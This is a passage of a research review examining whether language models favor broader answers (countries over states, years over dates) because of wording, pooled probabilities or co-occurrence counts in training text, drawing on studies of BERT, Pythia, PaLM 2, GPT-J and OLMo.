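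Earlier work had found that wording strongly affects BERT-Large's answers. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, wrote questions on 41 relations in which every correct answer to a relation was equally common. On average, the five most common correct answers covered only 8% of the questions, but the model's five most frequent answers made up 52% of its responses. Hiding the subject often changed the overall mix of answers little. In more than half of the relations, the mixes with and without the subject had a correlation above 0.6. In an older set of questions about where people had worked, the model was correct 40% of the time when the prompt said "was born in", but only 11% of the time when it said "used to work in".

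Cao and colleagues measured which names the model gave, not how broad they were. A model that answers "London" for everybody relies on the wording as much as one that always answers "England". Their results make it more believable that the wording drives the location scores, but don't explain why the wording would favor countries.

### Does the broad name pool many specific ones?

Huang and colleagues suggest that models do choose the broader answer when both are true. Their explanation resembles the pooling route described earlier, but here the model is uncertain because the researchers have hidden the subject, not because its memory is weak.

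Suppose, with invented figures, that writers name the state in 70% of sentences about a place's location and the country in 30%, and that 2% of the places they write about are in Australia. After "___ is located in", a perfectly calibrated model assigns "Australia" a probability of 0.6%. The Australian states share 1.4%, and if Victoria gets a quarter of that, its probability is 0.35%. "Australia" is therefore more likely than "Victoria", even though writers name the state more than twice as often as the country.

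A low score with the subject hidden is therefore consistent with both usage, where writers usually name the country, and pooling, where they usually name one of many states. The two explanations predict different results only when the prompt names the subject. Under pooling, a model that knew Carey River was in Victoria would then give "Victoria" a probability of about 70% in this example, and "Australia" could be the more likely answer only if the model was unsure of the state. Pooling can therefore explain the location scores of 42 to 50% only if the models were often unsure.

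Pooling alone also doesn't easily explain the results for birthplaces. With the subject hidden, every model chose the specific answer more often for birthplaces than for locations. If only pooling mattered, one might expect the opposite, because the world has far more towns than states or provinces, which should favor the country even more over a town than over a state. Usage could explain the result if writers nearly always name the town where someone was born. The single-token rule probably contributes too, because it removes most small towns and leaves cities like London, where a large share of a country's people are born.

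In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2024) studied how the same five models spread their probability across possible answers. They ran the models on the occupation, location and birthplace prompts from S-TEST and got the same scores. They then used WordNet to arrange the possible answers, so that "guitarist" and "singer" came under "musician", and "musician" under "artist". For each broader occupation, they added up the probabilities of all the words below it. Small probabilities on many specific words often added up to a large one for the broader category.

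For example, a model wrongly guessed that a composer called Push Button was a photographer, but every occupation it gave any probability to was a kind of artist. It seems to have learned that Push Button was an artist, but not which kind. Pooling requires partial knowledge like this, which the artificial biographies in the previous section could not reveal.

The same example shows that partial knowledge doesn't always produce a broader answer. "Artist" came out ahead only when the researchers added up the probabilities of the more specific words under it. The probability of the word "artist" itself depends on how often people write it in such sentences, and here it was lower than the probability of "photographer". The model therefore gave a wrong specific answer instead of a true broad one. For a model to choose a broad name, writers must also use that name fairly often, as they may do with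 countries.

### Broader names are more frequent only for places

Always picking the answer that appears less often in Wikipedia gave the specific one in 95% of location pairs and 86% of birthplace pairs, but did little better than chance for the other three relations. So in S-TEST, the broader answer is usually the more common one for places, but not for occupations, categories or parts.

Birthplace and location are therefore the only relations here that can test the co-occurrence explanation. For locations, models either leaned towards the broader answer or had no preference, but for birthplaces, four of the five leaned towards the specific answer.

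A model that always chose the more frequent name would score about 5% on location and 14% on birthplace. With the full prompt, no model scored below 42% on either, so the models were not simply choosing the more common word. With the subject hidden, their location scores fell to between 4 and 23%, much closer to the 5% expected from frequency alone, but their birthplace scores were still between 31 and 66%. Overall frequency could therefore explain the hidden-subject scores for "is located in" but not those for "was born in". How often each name follows each phrase might explain both, but Huang and colleagues did not count this.

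The near-50% figures for occupations and categories need not contradict Cheng and colleagues' WordNet result. That result was an average, whereas S-TEST counts how many pairs favor the broader word and how many favor the more specific one. The single-token rule may also remove many of the rare, specific words that would have made the difference larger.

The answer also depends on which words researchers choose. *Embedding Words as Distributions with a Bayesian Skip-gram Model* (2017) used two lists of word pairs, such as "kiwi" and "fruit", to test the rule that the more frequent word is the broader one. The rule did at least as well as either kind of trained model it was compared with on one list, but only 5% better than chance on the other.

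### Similarity is a poor substitute for co-occurrence

S-TEST does not count how often a subject appears with each answer. Its similarity test is the closest substitute, because names that appear in the same sentences may end up with similar vectors. Four of the five models placed the subject closer to the more specific answer more often than not, both for locations and for birthplaces. If similarity reflected subject-object co-occurrence, this would suggest that co-occurrence usually favors "Ontario" over "Canada", whereas the co-occurrence explanation assumes the opposite.

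But similarity can't be tracking co-occurrence closely. RoBERTa-Base and RoBERTa-Large were trained on the same text, so any count of names in that text is the same for both. The specific location scored higher in 66% of pairs for the base model but only 35% for the large one. For the two BERT models, which also shared their training text, the figures were 76% and 56%.

Cosine similarity also has a bias that could affect the test. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that BERT-Base's cosine similarities were too low for frequent words when compared with human judgements. One experiment used pairs of sentences containing the same word, which could have the same meaning in both or a different one. For the most frequent words, people had judged the meaning to be the same in 54% of pairs, but a cutoff on cosine similarity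 classed only 25% as the same. The broader name is the more frequent one in nearly all the location pairs in S-TEST, so the same bias would make "Canada" look less similar to "Toronto" than it should.

It is hard to judge how much this bias matters. When Zhou and colleagues compared two different words, as S-TEST does, frequency alone explained only about 6% of the variation in similarity. The bias also can't explain why RoBERTa-Large's similarities favored the broader location.

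Even an unbiased similarity score would not show which name appears more often with the subject. In the invented counts for Toronto in the first section, for example, "Canada" has the larger raw count but "Ontario" has the closer association. A similarity score might reflect the association while the model's answers follow the raw count.

### Did the models know the specific answer?

S-TEST takes the true answers from Wikidata and does not check whether the model encodes the specific one, as the co-occurrence explanation requires.

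The results from Boggust and colleagues suggest that the models often had not learned the specific answer. Across the five models and three relations, the specific answer was among a model's ten most probable words for 16 to 46% of prompts. So for most prompts, S-TEST compared the broader name with a specific name outside the model's top ten.

They also checked how often a true answer at any level of detail ranked above every false answer of the same type, such as every wrong place. For locations and birthplaces, this happened in at most 27% of prompts, so the highest-ranked place was usually wrong. For occupations, it happened in 1% to 17% of prompts, although some answers counted as false may have been true, because a person can have more than one occupation.

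Boggust and colleagues nonetheless conclude that models strongly prefer specific answers. They compared the most probable word at or below the specific answer in WordNet with the most probable word above it. For the four masked models, the first word was more probable in 79 to 100% of prompts, and in at least 96% of location prompts. For GPT-2, it was more probable in 98% of birthplace prompts but only 45% of location prompts.

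However, the specific answer in this comparison can be false. If the specific answer is Victoria, "Melbourne" also counts as specific because it is in Victoria, even if the river in the prompt is nowhere near the city. The model also gets several chances to rank one of these narrower names above "Australia". A high score could therefore mean the model often favors well-known cities, whether or not they are correct.

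BERT-Large chose the broader location in 58% of pairs, but that figure doesn't show how many of those pairs had a specific answer that the model encoded. A fairer test of the co-occurrence explanation would keep only the pairs whose specific answer the model encodes.

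## Do larger and newer models still do it?

The models in S-TEST date from 2018 and 2019. Studies of larger language models have mostly found the opposite fault, that the models make up details. But these studies don't make a model choose between two correct names, so they are only indirect evidence on whether larger models still answer "Canada" instead of "Ontario".

### Large models favor names over generic phrases

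Srinivas and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of left-to-right models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). All were trained on the Pile, a public text collection, so researchers can look up how often the training text mentions a name. The study covers eight relations, including people's birthplaces and the positions athletes play.

For each real subject, another language model invented similar names, such as Australian-sounding ones to replace Allan Peiper. The invented names are meant to represent people and companies that Pythia never encountered in training. To check this, Srinivas and colleagues sampled 1,000 names per relation, half of them real. The median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times in the training text, depending on the relation, while the median invented name appeared at most twice.

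This design almost eliminates subject-object co-occurrence, because a full name that never appears in the training text can't appear there with Melbourne or Australia. A model completing a sentence about where an invented person was born can use only the wording, the parts of the name and any added context.

Srinivas and colleagues compared completions by their surprisal, the negative log probability that pretraining also uses as its penalty, so lower surprisal means higher probability. The smaller models gave generic phrases such as "his hometown" and "a region in his country" a higher probability than names such as "Victoria", and the larger models did the reverse. The larger models favored names even for invented people, when the generic phrase was true and the name was wrong.

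The preference for names was stronger when the prompt included more context. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that the extra detail may make the models overconfident. The longer prompts about invented people also reuse details about real people, such as a cyclist's five Tours de France, and those details may suggest a place.

The larger models favored names even though their internal states distinguished real subjects from invented ones. Srinivas and colleagues detected this distinction with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. One probe used the activations at the end of the subject's name to classify the name as real or invented. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random real name above a random invented one, so guessing would give 50%. For models with more than two billion parameters, it scored above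 90%. It did worst on the places where people were born or died, perhaps because more of the invented names in that group appeared in the training text.

A second probe used the activations just before the completion to predict whether the model would write a name or a generic phrase. It did no better than chance in the early layers but much better in later ones, especially in the 12-billion-parameter model. Pythia's activations therefore contain information about both the subject's familiarity and the kind of completion to come, but an unfamiliar subject doesn't lead the model to write a generic phrase. A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it.

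### Why would size matter?

Srinivas and colleagues suggest that small models have too little capacity to store rare names, so they are more likely to produce phrases made of common words. Larger models can store the names and may then imitate online text such as Wikipedia and news reports, which is usually specific.

Two studies of word prediction support the first part of this explanation. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size, Training Data* (2024) found that models of all sizes learn to predict common words, but larger ones predict rare words more accurately. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) compared each word's surprisal in Pythia models with its rarity. The rank correlation (1 for identical orderings, 0 for unrelated ones) was between 0.40 and 0.61 and fell as the models grew.

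Larger models' predictions therefore seem to depend less on how common a word is overall. That counts against the simplest explanation, that models favor words that are frequent in the training text, but it doesn't show how closely large models follow a word's co-occurrence with a particular subject. They may learn those associations more thoroughly than small models do.

The measurement may explain part of the size effect. Srinivas and colleagues seem to average surprisal over the tokens of each completion, and averaging can change which completion appears to be preferred. Suppose a model gives "Victoria" a probability of 0.02 (a surprisal of 3.9). It gives "his" a probability of 0.01 (4.6) and then "hometown" 0.30 (1.2). "His hometown" has a total surprisal of 5.8, so the model is less likely to write it than "Victoria". But its average is 2.9 per token, which is lower than the 3.9 for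 "Victoria", so it appears to be the preferred completion.

Averaging surprisal over the parts of a name can also favor long names. Once a model has written "Wolver", the rest of "Wolverhampton" is almost certain, provided the model knows the name. Larger models know more names, so their average surprisal for rare names could be lower even if they were no more likely to start writing those names. Analyzing freely generated text would avoid this problem, but Srinivas and colleagues did so for only two model sizes, 1.4 and 12 billion parameters, and combined the results.

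Even a clear effect of model size here would not show whether large models say "Australia" when they could say "Victoria". A separate language model judged the completions and counted any named place as specific, so both answers would get the same score.

The judge also recorded whether each completion followed from the true answer, as "Australia" follows from "Victoria". A completion that is specific and true but doesn't name the expected place would usually be a broader answer. Srinivas and colleagues don't report how many of these there were, though the same data could show this.

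### Precise answers that are wrong

Yona and colleagues describe a similar problem in question answering. When they asked ChatGPT for the birth date of Mark Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester, its answers included March 22, May 19 and August 15, all in 1958. Bils was born on December 1, 1958, so these dates were wrong, but giving only the year would have been correct.

A broader answer is always at least as likely to be true as a specific answer it contains:

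$$P(\text{born in 1958}) \ge P(\text{born on March 22, 1958}).$$

But a language model ranks answers by how likely they are as text. If writers usually give the full date, a model that knows only the year may still produce a day and a month. The Bils answers show the kind of partial knowledge that the pooling explanation requires, but here it led to false detail instead of a broader answer.

To measure this, Yona and colleagues built GRANOLA-EQ, a benchmark of 12,452 questions with an average of 2.9 answers each, at different levels of detail. Google's PaLM 2-L model wrote the broader answers using descriptions from Wikidata. In a manual check of 358 answers, all were correct, though some were trivial or in the wrong order.

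Under greedy decoding, PaLM 2-L gave the most specific listed answer to 49.5% of the questions, a correct but broader answer to 5.6%, and a wrong answer to 44.9%. This is indirect evidence against a strong preference for broader answers. Answering "Canada" instead of "Ontario" would count toward the 5.6% whether or not the model had stored "Ontario", so the behavior that the co-occurrence explanation describes can account for at most 5.6% of PaLM 2-L's answers to these questions.

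Yona and colleagues also propose a way to get broader answers when a model is unsure, called Decoding with Response Aggregation, or DRAG. It has two steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. A language model reads the answers and states the most informative thing they have in common, or "I don't know" if they share nothing meaningful.

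For Bils, the second step should turn the three dates into "1958". If all the answers agree, it should leave them as they are.

Accepting a correct answer at any level of specificity, instead of only the most specific one, raised DRAG's accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points on average. This is the method's headline result, and it compares two ways of grading the same DRAG answers, not DRAG with greedy decoding. The same change in grading added only about 5 points for greedy decoding, because few of its answers were broad and correct.

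The medium-sized PaLM 2 model answered 50% of questions wrongly with greedy decoding and about 36% with DRAG. With DRAG, correct but broader answers rose from 5% to 20%, and the model declined to answer 7% of the time. These figures imply that fully specific correct answers fell from about 45% to 37%, so DRAG also gives vaguer answers to some questions that greedy decoding would have got exactly right.

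The benefit was greatest for obscure subjects. As subjects became less popular, the share of DRAG answers that matched the most specific level fell steeply, while the share correct at any level flattened. Yona and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of rare subjects, but that it is less detailed. They also point out that broader answers are easier to guess, for example from a Russian-sounding name.

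Later methods also try to make models less specific when they are uncertain. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) groups a model's sampled answers by meaning. It starts with the most common answer, adds the ones closest to it, and then writes a claim that covers the whole set. For the date of Brexit, a set that starts with 2020 would add 2019 before 2016. With this method, a seven-billion-parameter model was more accurate than GPT-4o on a difficult set of questions, under grading that accepted broader answers.

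In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) apply the idea to long texts. Their method splits a text into single claims and has the model rate its confidence in each. It then writes broader versions of the doubtful claims and keeps the most specific version that passes a confidence threshold. Suppose a model is 60% confident that Amelia Earhart was born on July 24, 1897, 80% confident of the month and 95% confident of the year. With a threshold of 85%, the text would include only the year of her birth. Across five models, the method gave a better balance between accuracy and detail than deleting the doubtful claims.

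### How detailed are newer models' answers?

Ellinger and colleagues created Granuscore to measure how broad or detailed a text is, on a scale from 0 (most detailed) to 100 (broadest). "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29. Replacing "San Diego" with "California" raises the score to 40, and using "the United States" instead raises it to 55.

Granuscore relies on a model trained on WordNet that places general concepts near the center of a mathematical space and specific ones farther out. It combines a phrase's distance from the center with its similarity to 999 fixed reference names, and decision trees trained on GRANOLA-EQ convert these numbers into a score. On answers held back from training, Granuscore correctly ordered 89% of pairs of answers to the same question.

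Ellinger and colleagues then applied it to 16,689 questions from four benchmarks. They tested five models, from Qwen3 0.6B to the much larger DeepSeek V3.2, and ran one of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Wrong responses averaged 66.0 and correct ones 69.6, so the wrong ones were slightly more detailed, as Yona and colleagues' results would suggest.

But the questions the models got wrong also called for more detailed answers. Their reference answers scored 46 on average, against 59 for the questions the models got right. The models may therefore have been wrong because the questions were harder, not because the models chose too much detail.

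Wrong responses scored about 20 points broader on Granuscore than the reference answers, and correct ones about 10 points broader. Granuscore averages over a whole response, including any words repeated from the question, so this isn't good evidence that the models switched to safer answers. The average score of wrong responses varied little between the models (standard deviation 1.4 points), so size seems to have made little difference to overall detail. However, an average over whole responses could hide a switch from "Ontario" to "Canada".

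Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, tested 36 models, including leading ones of that year, on 6,000 difficult questions. They graded answers as "partially correct" if they were accurate but at the wrong level of detail, such as "25" when the reference answer is 24.8. They don't report how often the models received this label, but their other figures set an upper limit on it. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered 39% of questions correctly and gave a wrong answer to 81% of the rest, so partially correct answers and refusals together made up about 12% of its responses.

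The share of broader answers must be even lower, since the label also covers answers with too much detail. In Calderon and colleagues' benchmark, answers at another level of detail and unattempted ones together made up less than 5% of responses. However, the questions in both benchmarks specify the kind of answer required. If a question asks for a number to one decimal place, the response can't show how much detail the model would give without that instruction.

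The clearest recent evidence of overly broad answers comes from models that identify images. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (2026) found that their answers were mostly correct but tended to be generic, such as "bird" for a picture of a particular species. On images whose categories were hardest to tell apart, almost 75% of the answers were generic. Some remained too broad even when the researchers took the best of 64 attempts, which suggests that the models couldn't always identify the exact category. Current models can therefore default to broad answers, but co-occurrence with a subject named in the prompt can't explain these results, because an image prompt doesn't name its subject.

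### What changes with scale, and what remains untested

More capable models may be more accurate at every level of detail and still often get the finest details wrong. *GPSBench* (2026) tested whether models could identify places from their GPS coordinates. Qwen3-8B, which has eight billion parameters, got the country right 59.4% of the time and the city 1.0% of the time. The much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro got the country right 96.8% of the time and the city 23.0% of the time. When Gemini got the city wrong, it still got the country right about 96% of the time. A strong model can therefore have the partial knowledge that pooling requires, at least about coordinates.

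A model with that knowledge won't necessarily fall back on the broader answer. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open-weight models answered more questions correctly, but the share of their remaining responses that were wrong did not consistently fall. It should have fallen if larger models had learned to fall back on true but broader answers, because partially correct answers don't count as wrong.

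The effect of model size also seems to depend on which answers the model is choosing between. Larger Pythia models favored names over generic phrases, but in S-TEST the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa chose the broader of two place names more often than the smaller versions did. Those four models cover only a narrow range of sizes, so the S-TEST trend may not continue in today's much larger models.

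No published study appears to have tested the choice between "Ontario" and "Canada" on the most capable models available. Researchers could have a model that encodes "Ontario" complete "Toronto is located in" freely, and count "Ontario, Canada" separately from "Canada" alone. The Pythia models would be useful to test first because they share the same public training text, so researchers could see whether the answer changes with model size while the co-occurrence counts stay the same.

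## How closely do answers follow co-occurrence counts?

GPT-J and the three smaller GPT-Neo models were trained on the Pile, as were the Pythia models. In 2023, Kang and Choi counted how often names appear together in the Pile and compared those counts with answers from the older GPT-J and GPT-Neo models. This comparison can't be made with S-TEST.

### Counts alone match GPT-J's score

Kang and Choi used LAMA, a collection of Wikidata facts from 41 relations, such as where people were born and which company owns another. They tested the models on 8,856 facts, each written as an unfinished sentence such as "The capital of Canada is". For each subject and candidate answer, they counted the documents in the Pile that contain both.

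A simple baseline uses no language model and always picks the candidate that appears with the subject in the most documents. It got about 60% of the facts right when the candidates were limited to words that correctly answer some question about the same relation. GPT-J did about as well when choosing from the same lists.

Counts don't reflect the relation being asked about, but the lists partly make up for this. For example, a list that contains only birthplaces keeps the rule from answering with a person's employer.

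Equal scores also don't show that the rule and GPT-J get the same facts right. If each gets 60% right, the facts both get right could be anywhere from 20% to 60% of the total.

Kang and Choi's next comparison looks at facts more closely. For each one, they calculated the share of the subject's documents that contain the right answer:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{subject}) = \frac{\text{documents with both}}{\text{documents with the subject}}.$$

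The models answered correctly less often when this share was lower. This was true for all four model sizes, even after further training on LAMA facts. The models also had more trouble learning facts from that further training if the Pile rarely paired the two names. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed the same pattern, although Kang and Choi had to use the Pile as a stand-in because the training text for those two models is undisclosed.

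But the same pattern would appear if the models learned facts from sentences that state them. "Ottawa" and "Canada" appear together in many documents partly because many documents say that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. *Beyond Math and Code* audited 700 generated sentences and found that 81% were correct when the training text paired the names in them at least 20 times, against 24% when it never did. So a high count is often a sign that the text contains the fact.

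*NanoKnow* (2026) counted only documents that a language model had confirmed answer the question, which comes closer to measuring stated facts than counting co-occurrences does. Nanochat, a small open model, was more than twice as accurate on questions with frequent answers as on questions with rare ones. Since accuracy also rises with the number of documents that answer the question, a correlation with co-occurrence can't show whether documents that mention the same terms without answering it matter.

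### Which wrong answers does GPT-J choose?

Errors are more informative, because the right answer and the most frequent one can then be different words. Kang and Choi found that in 38% of GPT-J's errors, GPT-J's answer shares more documents with the subject than the right answer does. The table groups the errors as they did, by how often the right answer appears with the subject, measured by the same share as before.

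| Share of the subject's documents that contain the right answer | Errors in which the chosen word co-occurs more | Average share for the chosen word | Average share for the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| 1/2 or more | 15% | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 42% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 1/8 to 1/4 | 56% | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 1/16 to 1/8 | 70% | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| 1/32 to 1/16 | 78% | 0.30 | 0.05 |
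| 1/64 to 1/32 | 85% | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Below 1/64 | 95% | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| **All errors** | **38%** | **0.35** | **0.46** |

The overall figure of 38% is low for a model that is supposed to follow the counts. If a model always chose the candidate that co-occurs most often with the subject, all of its errors, apart from ties, would fall into Kang and Choi's category. In 62% of GPT-J's errors, the chosen word co-occurred with the subject no more often than the right answer did, so most of its errors need another explanation. Across all errors, the right answer had the higher average share.

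Part of the rise from 0% to 95% is arithmetic. In the top row, the right answer appears in every document that mentions the subject, so no other word can appear with the subject in more documents. In the bottom row, the right answer is so rare that a model could easily do better by guessing at random.

How easily depends on the right answer's rank. If it has the *k*-th highest count among *n* candidates, a random wrong guess has a higher count with probability

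$$\frac{k-1}{n-1}.$$

If 40 candidates are ranked by how often they appear with the subject and the right answer is 38th, a wrong answer picked at random has a 37/39 chance, or about 95%, of ranking above it. Random guessing would then match GPT-J's figure. If the right answer were third, because most candidates never appear with the subject, the chance would be only about 5%. Kang and Choi report no such baseline in the main text or the appendices, so the 95% alone doesn't show that the model prefers words that often appear with the subject.

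The average shares are better evidence. A wrong word with a share of only about 0.02 would rank above a right answer with 0.01, but the wrong words GPT-J gave in those cases averaged 0.26, meaning they appeared in about a quarter of the documents that mention the subject. Random guesses from a list of mostly unrelated names would probably have a much lower average.

The standard deviation in that row is 0.30, larger than the average, so some chosen words had very high shares and many must have had low ones. Kang and Choi's conclusion that models hardly ever generate words with low counts is stronger than an average can support.

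The other problem is that some words appear in many documents whatever the subject. If GPT-J ignored the subject and answered "London" to every question about a birthplace, "London" would still have a fairly high share for most people. This is a serious possibility, because Cao and colleagues found that BERT-Large gave the same few names over and over. Ruling it out would require comparing the 0.26 with how often the same words appear in the Pile as a whole. Kang and Choi made that kind of adjustment when they tested rules based on counts, but not when they analyzed the errors.

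### Were any of the errors broader answers?

Kang and Choi list five of GPT-J's errors with their counts.

| Prompt | Right answer | GPT-J's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tim Mitchell was born in | Detroit (19 documents) | London (246) |
| Yutaka Abe died in | Kyoto (14) | Tokyo (43) |
| La Promesse was created in | Belgium (87) | France (3,420) |
| Bell Labs is owned by | Nokia (1,744) | Google (5,167) |
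| Were Ilu is located in | Ethiopia (129) | Israel (254) |

All five are common wrong answers. None is a true but less specific answer, like "Canada" when "Ontario" is also true. For example, Tokyo does not contain Kyoto, and France does not contain Belgium. The counts can also be misleading because people can share a name. The 246 documents that mention both "Tim Mitchell" and London include any that mention a different Tim Mitchell.

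The totals may still include some broader answers, because LAMA uses the wording "is located in" for four relations: a place's country, continent, administrative region and general location. These relations make up about 12% of the test facts (1,055 of 8,856). A prompt like "Toronto is located in" could have "Canada" as its expected answer under one relation and "Ontario" under another.

Suppose the expected answer is "Ontario" and GPT-J says "Canada". Kang and Choi set aside other correct answers only when they belong to the same relation, so this true answer could count as an error. If "Canada" shared more documents with Toronto than "Ontario" did, it would count towards the 38%. The candidate lists may exclude some of these cases, but probably not all, since a country is the right answer when the subject is a province. Sorting the errors on these four relations into false answers and answers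 that are only broader than expected would be a simple check, and it would bear more directly on the Toronto example than any of the five errors in the table.

### Strong correlations for groups, weak ones for single facts

More recent studies report a much closer fit between frequency and recall. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* tested OLMo-7B, an open model with public training text, on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. As in Kang and Choi's study, a fact's frequency was the number of documents that contained both its subject and its answer. The correlation between the logarithm of this frequency and the probability of a correct answer was 0.93, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship.

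This figure combines all 12 languages, which probably makes it higher. The training text is mostly English, so the facts appear far more often in English than in Arabic, and OLMo-7B was right about 80% of the time in English and 18% in Arabic. These differences would produce a correlation across languages even if frequency had no effect within either one. Within each language, the model did recall frequent facts more often, but the relationship was less useful for predicting single answers.

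For each language, the researchers in the study looked for the frequency cutoff that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't. They repeated this after removing facts whose names are spelled the same in another language, which left 914 facts in English. The best cutoff, 108 documents, classified 82.2% of these correctly. Guessing that the model recalls every fact would have been right 81.7% of the time, so the cutoff classified only four more facts correctly.

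In English, the cutoff did little better than always guessing the more common outcome, partly because only 18 facts fell below it. The model recalled 7 of those 18, against 83% of the rest, so frequency may well matter for rare facts. But frequency explains little about why the model missed 156 frequent facts. The cutoff also did little better than guessing in the other languages, with a gain of about five percentage points in Spanish and less than two in each of the others.

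*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) compared accuracy on individual questions with the frequency of each question's subject alone, counted under all its names. Across ten models from three open families, the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of this frequency was only 0.15 to 0.22.

Correlations of 0.2 and 0.93 can describe much the same behavior if one is calculated from single answers and the other from group averages. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly rises steadily from 30% for the rarest subjects to 70% for the most common. If researchers average the answers over large groups of subjects with similar frequency, the correlation between frequency and accuracy will be close to 1. If they instead score each answer as right or wrong and don't average, it will be only about 0.23. Frequency can therefore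 have a regular effect on average accuracy and still explain little of the variation between single answers.

Some of the weakness also comes from how researchers count. Nishida and colleagues found that Pythia-12B correctly called David Guetta a DJ, but said "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. A count of one name misses passages that use the other. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) also describe the opposite problem, where a search for "Buffalo" finds both the city and its football team. They labeled every mention of a person, place or thing in the English Wikipedia, including indirect ones such as "the team". For some searches by name, as few as 27% of the retrieved passages were relevant, while searches using the labels stayed above 97%. Errors like these usually make a real relationship look weaker, so studies that match names as strings of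 letters, including Kang and Choi's, may understate it.

With the better counts, accuracy differed greatly between common and rare pairs. OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, correctly answered 13.9% of a standard set of questions overall, but 74% of those whose subject and answer often appear together. This result measures how often the model answers correctly, and doesn't show that it would have given a competing answer with a higher count.

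### Raw counts or exclusive association?

Raw co-occurrence counts tend to be higher for names that are common overall. *Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks* (2025) tested a measure that corrects for this. For example, "Apple" appears in many contexts, including ones about fruit, while "NVIDIA" nearly always refers to the company. NVIDIA's headquarters should therefore be easier for a model to learn, even if the two companies appear with their home cities equally often.

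The measure is based on mutual information:

$$I(s,o) = P(s,o)\,\log\frac{P(s,o)}{P(s)\,P(o)}.$$

Here $P(s,o)$ is the share of paragraphs that contain both the subject and the answer, and $P(s)$ and $P(o)$ are the shares that contain the subject and the answer, respectively. The fraction compares how often the two appear together with how often they would appear together by chance. When they are unrelated, the fraction is 1 and the whole expression is zero.

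If the text in the first section's invented Toronto example had a million sentences, the scores, in thousandths, would be 1.49 for Montreal, 1.38 for Ontario, 1.26 for Canada and zero for the United States. Canada has the highest raw count but only the third-highest score, because it appears in so many sentences that have nothing to do with Toronto. The measure can still rank a wrong answer first, as it does with Montreal.

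The researchers tested how well mutual information predicts accuracy on 12,468 facts, using four models with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters. They trained three of the models themselves, asked about each fact in 20 wordings, and collected 20 answers to each wording. Mutual information explained 78% to 84% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 68% to 75% for raw co-occurrence.

These percentages again describe averages over groups of facts with similar scores. For single facts, the predicted accuracy was typically off by 22 to 24 percentage points with mutual information and 24 to 26 with raw counts, so exclusive association is only a slightly better predictor than raw counts.

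If models used something like mutual information to choose between answers, broader names would lose much of their advantage, weakening the co-occurrence explanation. But the study compares different facts, such as the headquarters of Apple and NVIDIA, rather than different answers to one question. A fact could be easier to learn when its two names appear more exclusively with each other, even if a model that hasn't learned the fact chooses an answer by raw count.

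A model's answer may follow co-occurrence with words in the question other than its subject. Wang and colleagues describe a question about the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve that the model answered with the Association for Computing Machinery. The right answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. On their measure of how much two names' articles overlap, the wrong answer scored only 0.0006 with Adve's name but 0.0785 with "computer scientist", about eight times the right answer's score.

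Counts for the subject alone would not show this link. But most questions contain several words, and after an error researchers can often find one that co-occurs with the wrong answer. To show that such associations predict errors, they would need to choose the word before seeing the model's answer.

### Do models favor names they have seen more often?

A simpler possibility is that models favor names that are frequent overall, whether or not they appear with the subject. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) tested the weaker claim that models' popularity judgments reflect how frequent a name is. They counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two OLMo models. Then they repeatedly asked the models which of two names was more popular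 and used the answers to rank the names. The average correlation between the rankings and the counts was 0.74 for the seven-billion-parameter model and 0.80 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

These correlations are hard to interpret because of how the names were chosen. For each type, Mozafari and colleagues took the 200 least mentioned and the 200 most mentioned names from a larger sample and left out the rest. A ranking that put the famous names above the obscure ones, but ordered the names within each group at random, would have a correlation of 0.75 with the counts.

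The fit was weaker within each half. For the larger model, the average correlation was 0.51 among the famous names and 0.31 among the obscure ones. Both models' answers therefore reflect how often a name appeared to some extent, but not precisely for rare names. Since the question was about popularity, frequency was a reasonable basis for the answer, and the models weren't giving a popular name in place of a correct one.

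In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied questions where the more frequently mentioned name can be the wrong answer, such as whether France or Brazil is larger. The training text of the OLMo-2 models mentions France about three times as often as Brazil, but Brazil is larger. At various points in training, they measured how well three things predicted a model's choices: which name was more frequent, which came first in the question, and which was correct.

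Early in training, name frequency predicted the models' choices best. At the earliest public stage, it was the best predictor for OLMo-2 32B on 15 of 18 kinds of question, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller value, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. The models then began choosing by position. When asked which country was larger, the 32B model began to choose by actual size after about 400 billion tokens, and the 13B model after about a trillion. The 1B and 7B models kept choosing by position.

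On this question, then, all four models relied on frequency mostly early in training, and only the two larger ones went on to learn the correct comparison. The much smaller models that Chan and colleagues trained themselves still relied on frequency somewhat at the end of training, doing better when the right answer was the more frequent name.

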